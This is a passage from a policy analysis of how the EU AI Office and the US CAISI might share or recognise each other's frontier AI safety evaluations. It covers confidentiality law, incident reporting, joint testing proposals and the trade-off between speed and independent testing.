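| CAISI's unclassified hacking tests | Yes, if it also received the methods and samples of the model's output |
| The NSA's classified cyber benchmark | No, because it could see neither the tasks nor the score |
| CAISI's tests on biological and chemical weapons | In part, because some questions and answers may be secret |
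| An auditor's report under the White House Accord | In part, because it covers the company's controls and not necessarily the model's abilities |

CAISI's main programme does not cover harmful manipulation, radiological and nuclear weapons, or risks to fundamental rights, so the AI Office would still need evidence on these. It could not rely on a California report for that evidence, because the model is below the state's threshold of 10^26 operations.

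Even the most reusable results can go out of date. Suppose a model solves 30% of CAISI's hacking challenges in April, and the developer then trains it further on programming. By June it might solve 45%. The AI Office would need to know which version CAISI had tested, and it should repeat at least some of the tasks on the version for sale.

Some European results would also be useful to American officials. The Code requires the developer to assess the risk of loss of control, so the developer's Model Report would contain evidence on that risk that the NSA's benchmark does not provide. The developer could simply give them the same evidence.

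### Legal limits on sharing results

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission may share this information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. CAISI is not a regulator in the ordinary sense, since it cannot give companies orders. The Commission could therefore share a developer's report with CAISI only if it read the article broadly or the developer consented.

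American officials face similar limits. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. In 2012 Congress gave the FDA express permission to share trade secrets from drug inspections with trusted foreign regulators. That permission later helped the revived agreement on medicines. CAISI has no comparable permission.

The companies' worries go beyond leaks to competitors. CAISI's agreements are also meant to help the US government understand international competition in AI, according to InfoCom's *Η αμερικανική κυβέρνηση θα αξιολογεί νέα μοντέλα AI* (2026). A European developer such as Mistral might not want the Commission to send its test results to an office with that task. American developers also have doubts about European security. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that when journalists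 asked in May 2026 how the Commission would protect a powerful model if it got access, its spokesman promised necessary precautions but gave no specifics.

Classification is a higher barrier, but the NSA could still legally share a benchmark score with cleared European officials under a 2007 US–EU agreement on protecting each other's classified information. It has no obligation to do so. Even a short statement that a model had passed the threshold would help the AI Office decide how closely to look at hacking risk, without revealing any of the questions.

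The hardest legal problem is that the AI Office can fine developers and CAISI cannot. If developers expected CAISI to pass every bad result to the AI Office, some would give CAISI less access, and both governments would learn less. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out the same difference between the AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The aviation agreement offers a partial solution. It generally requires a company's written consent before an agency shares that company's secrets with anyone else. CAISI could add a term to its agreements allowing developers to forward unclassified results to the AI Office. Developers with good results would want to do this. The Office could then ask those that withheld results to explain why, and use its own legal powers if the answer was unconvincing.

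### The main proposals

Sharing incident reports would be the easiest first step, because each side could keep its own tests and rules. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that the EU and Britain share an incident registry with matching definitions but monitor the most sensitive cases separately. The rejected French plan for a G7 group also included sharing incident information. American officials now have more to share, since Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times.

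Agreeing on what to report could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had not settled which ones must be reported. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good test of any new definition, because it fell into a gap in both European and American rules.

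Common test protocols would go further. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, wants the EU to specify evaluations clearly enough that a regulator in one country can interpret results produced by an evaluator in another. If one set of documents served several countries, companies would adopt it to save money. Christoph concedes that this works best with countries that import AI, a serious limitation here because the United States builds most of it.

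A shared protocol would also have to cover the testers' judgements. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers make important decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This may be more useful for mutual recognition than a single compulsory test. The AI Office could accept a CAISI result when the two bodies had made similar choices and repeat the test when they had not.

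Joint evaluators would let officials see the same evidence at the same time. The FAA says the aviation agreement allows it and EASA to certify an aircraft jointly where appropriate. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would give Europeans similar access without an American partner. Thurnherr and colleagues more cautiously recommend joint evaluations after release, and would keep tests that need sensitive information separate, even between the EU and Britain.

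FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes proposals for federally funded US research centres to act as outside assessors and for NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Neither proposal is aimed at Europe, but if the criteria were published, a European bank or agency would at least know how to qualify. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the European Commission adopted an action plan in July 2026 to strengthen its own evaluation work and create structured ways of getting secure access to advanced models. The AI Office would be a more useful partner if it could contribute good tests of its own.

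The biggest change would come from Rasser's proposal for a security review agency, established by statute and open to recognition by allies. The agency could have permanent staff, published procedures and legal permission to share results, all of which CAISI lacks. It would also give the AI Office a counterpart that developers could not simply refuse.

Much would depend on how Congress wrote the law. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to make CAISI's evaluation compulsory without letting CAISI block a release. Under that proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers giving CAISI the power to decide whether a model is safe to release. It counts CAISI's closeness to the Commerce Department's export-control office as an advantage, but Europeans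 who remember June 2026 may see it as a reason for caution, since that office could cut off their access to a model.

None of this is likely soon. In April 2026 the Brussels think tank CERRE judged a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for now and recommended more modest steps towards mutual understanding. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has kept calling for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations despite American resistance.

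### Speed against independence

The AI Office could gain a lot from relying on American tests. If testing a model for the Code's four main risks takes 400 working days, and reliable American results covered hacking and most weapons risks, the Office might save nearly half of that time. If its 36 evaluators could spend a quarter of their time on testing, it could then examine about nine models a year instead of four or five. It would also benefit from American experts who have seen unreleased models and classified evidence.

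But a second test can catch what the first one missed. Suppose that each office has an 80% chance of noticing a certain dangerous ability, and that their tests are independent. The chance that at least one notices it is:

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96, or 96%

If the AI Office accepted CAISI's result instead of running its own test, the chance would fall to 80%. The real loss would be smaller, because two offices using similar methods tend to miss the same things. Still, the American and British tests of o1 in 2024 gave conflicting results about its hacking ability, and one test alone would not have revealed the conflict.

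The best compromise is for the AI Office to reuse American measurements but decide for itself whether the risk is acceptable. For example, it could accept a model's hacking score, check a random sample of the tasks, and spend the time saved on testing for manipulation and loss of control. Making its own decision would also keep it from adopting the weaker American review by default. Accepting the American review in full would make sense only for low-risk updates, and only after several years of comparing results.

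American politics is harder to guard against. In January 2026 Trump threatened to strip Canadian aircraft of their certification and impose a 50% tariff on them until Canada approved several Gulfstream jets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Threatens Canada With More Tariffs Over Jet Snag* (2026). Days later the head of the FAA said he expected other countries to accept the agency's certifications, according to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026). A new agreement on AI tests would be at least as exposed to political pressure as agreements in aviation, where the engineering is mature and the agencies have worked together for decades.

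American companies would also depend on the Commission, which might become slower to accept CAISI's results if it were angry about tariffs. An AI agreement could make such pressure less effective by copying the aviation rules on 30 days' notice and the continued validity of earlier approvals. But those rules would protect only the test results, so the AI Office could hold a valid American test report for a model that Europeans were no longer allowed to use. Access to the models would still depend on export controls and the companies' own decisions, which *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes as fragmented and ad hoc.
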